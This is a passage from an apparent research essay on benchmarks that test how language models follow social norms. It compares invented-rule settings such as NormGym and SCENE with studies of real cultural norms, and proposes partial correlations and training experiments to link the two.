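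Researchers need conversations with plenty of rudeness to test whether a judge can detect it. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) creates them by placing a model in a group chat with a hidden norm. The other members are language models that have access to the norm and react when the newcomer breaks it. Gemini 3 Flash plays those members and also judges the results, and one of the six newcomers is Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jacniacki and Bilski warn that the judge may be biased towards that related model. The correlated errors that Strimling and colleagues found suggest a further risk, since a judge may miss mistakes that it would also make.

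### Reactions in real groups

Authored worlds tend to make the consequences of a violation clearer than they are in real life. In *SCENE*, newcomers apologised or changed course after 80.4% of direct rebukes but only 61.4% of mocking imitations. The difference is approximate, because the judge often classified a reaction as a different type from the one the scenario called for. A model that responds well to a clear signal, such as a red X, could still miss mockery.

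Real people also let many violations pass. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that models expect observers of a broken norm to punish and intervene more than people expect them to. Open models overestimated observers' anger by up to 27%, while people generally preferred restraint. Every violation in NormGym draws a sanction, so a model that always expects one will be right in NormGym but often wrong about real life. Versu is more lifelike here because its characters can forgive or ignore a violation.

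### Following the rules of this group

Even if the third premise is false, it would still be worth measuring how closely a model follows stated local rules. Hosts ask guests to take off their shoes, forums publish their rules, and managers tell staff to address customers by surname. A model that applies general good manners instead of such rules will sometimes give offence. A test with invented rules can detect this without relying on any claim about how human minds work.

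General knowledge of manners is a poor substitute for local information, partly because norms differ so much between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) draws on ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. In the study, GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average rating.

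All four models underestimated the differences between societies, producing differences less than half as large as the survey's. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For the average scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey averages across societies at only 0.23 to 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper.

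Prompting in the local language helped a little. Algeria and Saudi Arabia were a useful comparison because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but none of the models reproduced the difference between them in either language. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to those they gave for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest.

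These results are consistent with the high scores on American norms, since a model can predict one society's manners very well and still predict poorly how another's differ. The survey's participants were mostly students, but this probably doesn't explain the errors, since asking GPT-5 about students specifically barely improved its accuracy.

*SCENE* found a similar problem in small groups. Its norms come in opposing pairs, so a model with fixed habits cannot do well on both norms in a pair. Averaged across the six models, compliance was 99.3% in groups that expected first names and other informal address, but 64.3% in groups that expected formality. The models also complied more often with norms for long answers than with norms for short ones. The models had to infer these norms, so the results don't show how well they would comply if the norms were stated. A rule system could test that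 by running the same conversation under each norm in a pair.

A high score for fidelity would not always be desirable, because some groups have cruel norms. Jacniacki and Bilski warn that agents which are better at picking up norms may also copy toxic behaviour. A test that rewards only compliance would count this as success, so it needs some rules that a decent person would refuse to follow, scored separately.

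### Evidence that could connect the two

One way to test the third premise is to check whether models that do well with invented rules also do well on tests based on human judgement. No such comparison exists for *Prom Week* or Versu. It is barely possible for the newer tests, because only Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested on both NormGym and *SCENE*, and no model was tested on both NormGym and *NormAct*.

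The closest evidence comes from *SocialGym*, in which ten models played 22 games that a program scored. He, Zhou and Sap compared the results with those from other benchmarks, including *FANToM*, which tests theory of mind, and *PrivacyLens*, which tests whether a model recognises when sharing private information is inappropriate. In two of the games, Chameleon and Spyfall, most players know a secret that they must not reveal to a hidden opponent.

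| In the games | Correlation with two tests of general knowledge | With *FANToM* | With *PrivacyLens* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning games with hidden roles | 0.76 and 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Keeping the secret in Chameleon | 0.34 to 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Keeping the secret in Spyfall | 0.34 to 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

The first row is weak evidence of a shared social ability, because stronger models tend to do better at everything. The other two rows are more interesting because models that kept an invented secret were also better at recognising real norms of privacy, and general knowledge was less closely related to either game. But with only ten models, a correlation of 0.65 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.9. Most of the models were also small, and keeping a secret to win a game isn't the same as respecting someone's privacy.

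A larger study would need to separate social ability from general ability. A partial correlation does this by estimating how closely two scores are related among models that are equal on a third:

```
             r(A,B) − r(A,G) × r(B,G)
r(A,B|G) = ─────────────────────────────
           √(1 − r(A,G)²) × √(1 − r(B,G)²)
```

Suppose scores on a test with invented rules correlate at 0.80 with scores on a test of real norms. If both tests also correlate at 0.85 with a test of general reasoning, the partial correlation between them, controlling for general reasoning, is only 0.28, so general reasoning explains most of the relationship. If both correlate with the general reasoning test at 0.50, the partial correlation is 0.73, which would be good support for the third premise.

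Training experiments could provide stronger evidence because they can change one thing at a time. Existing studies don't test whether training on invented norms helps models with real ones. NormGym's training produced small gains on unfamiliar norms, but those norms came from the same invented world. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to describe the norm in a scene, and its descriptions raised Gemini 3 Pro's compliance from 21.6% to 50.2%, but the training images showed familiar norms. A more direct test would train one copy of a model on invented social rules and another on equally complicated rules about, say, warehouse stock. The social content would have mattered if only the first copy improved on *SCENE* or *NormAct*. If both improved equally, training on the invented society would have taught the model nothing beyond careful rule-following.

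Some people have already played NormGym, and Zhou, Zhu and colleagues found that people completed more of their goals than GPT-4 in *SOTOPIA*'s hardest scenarios. These comparisons show that people can do the tasks, but not whether those who do best also handle real norms well. Researchers could find out by giving the same participants NormGym, a reasoning test and a survey like that of Strimling and colleagues, in which they would predict the average rating, as the models did.
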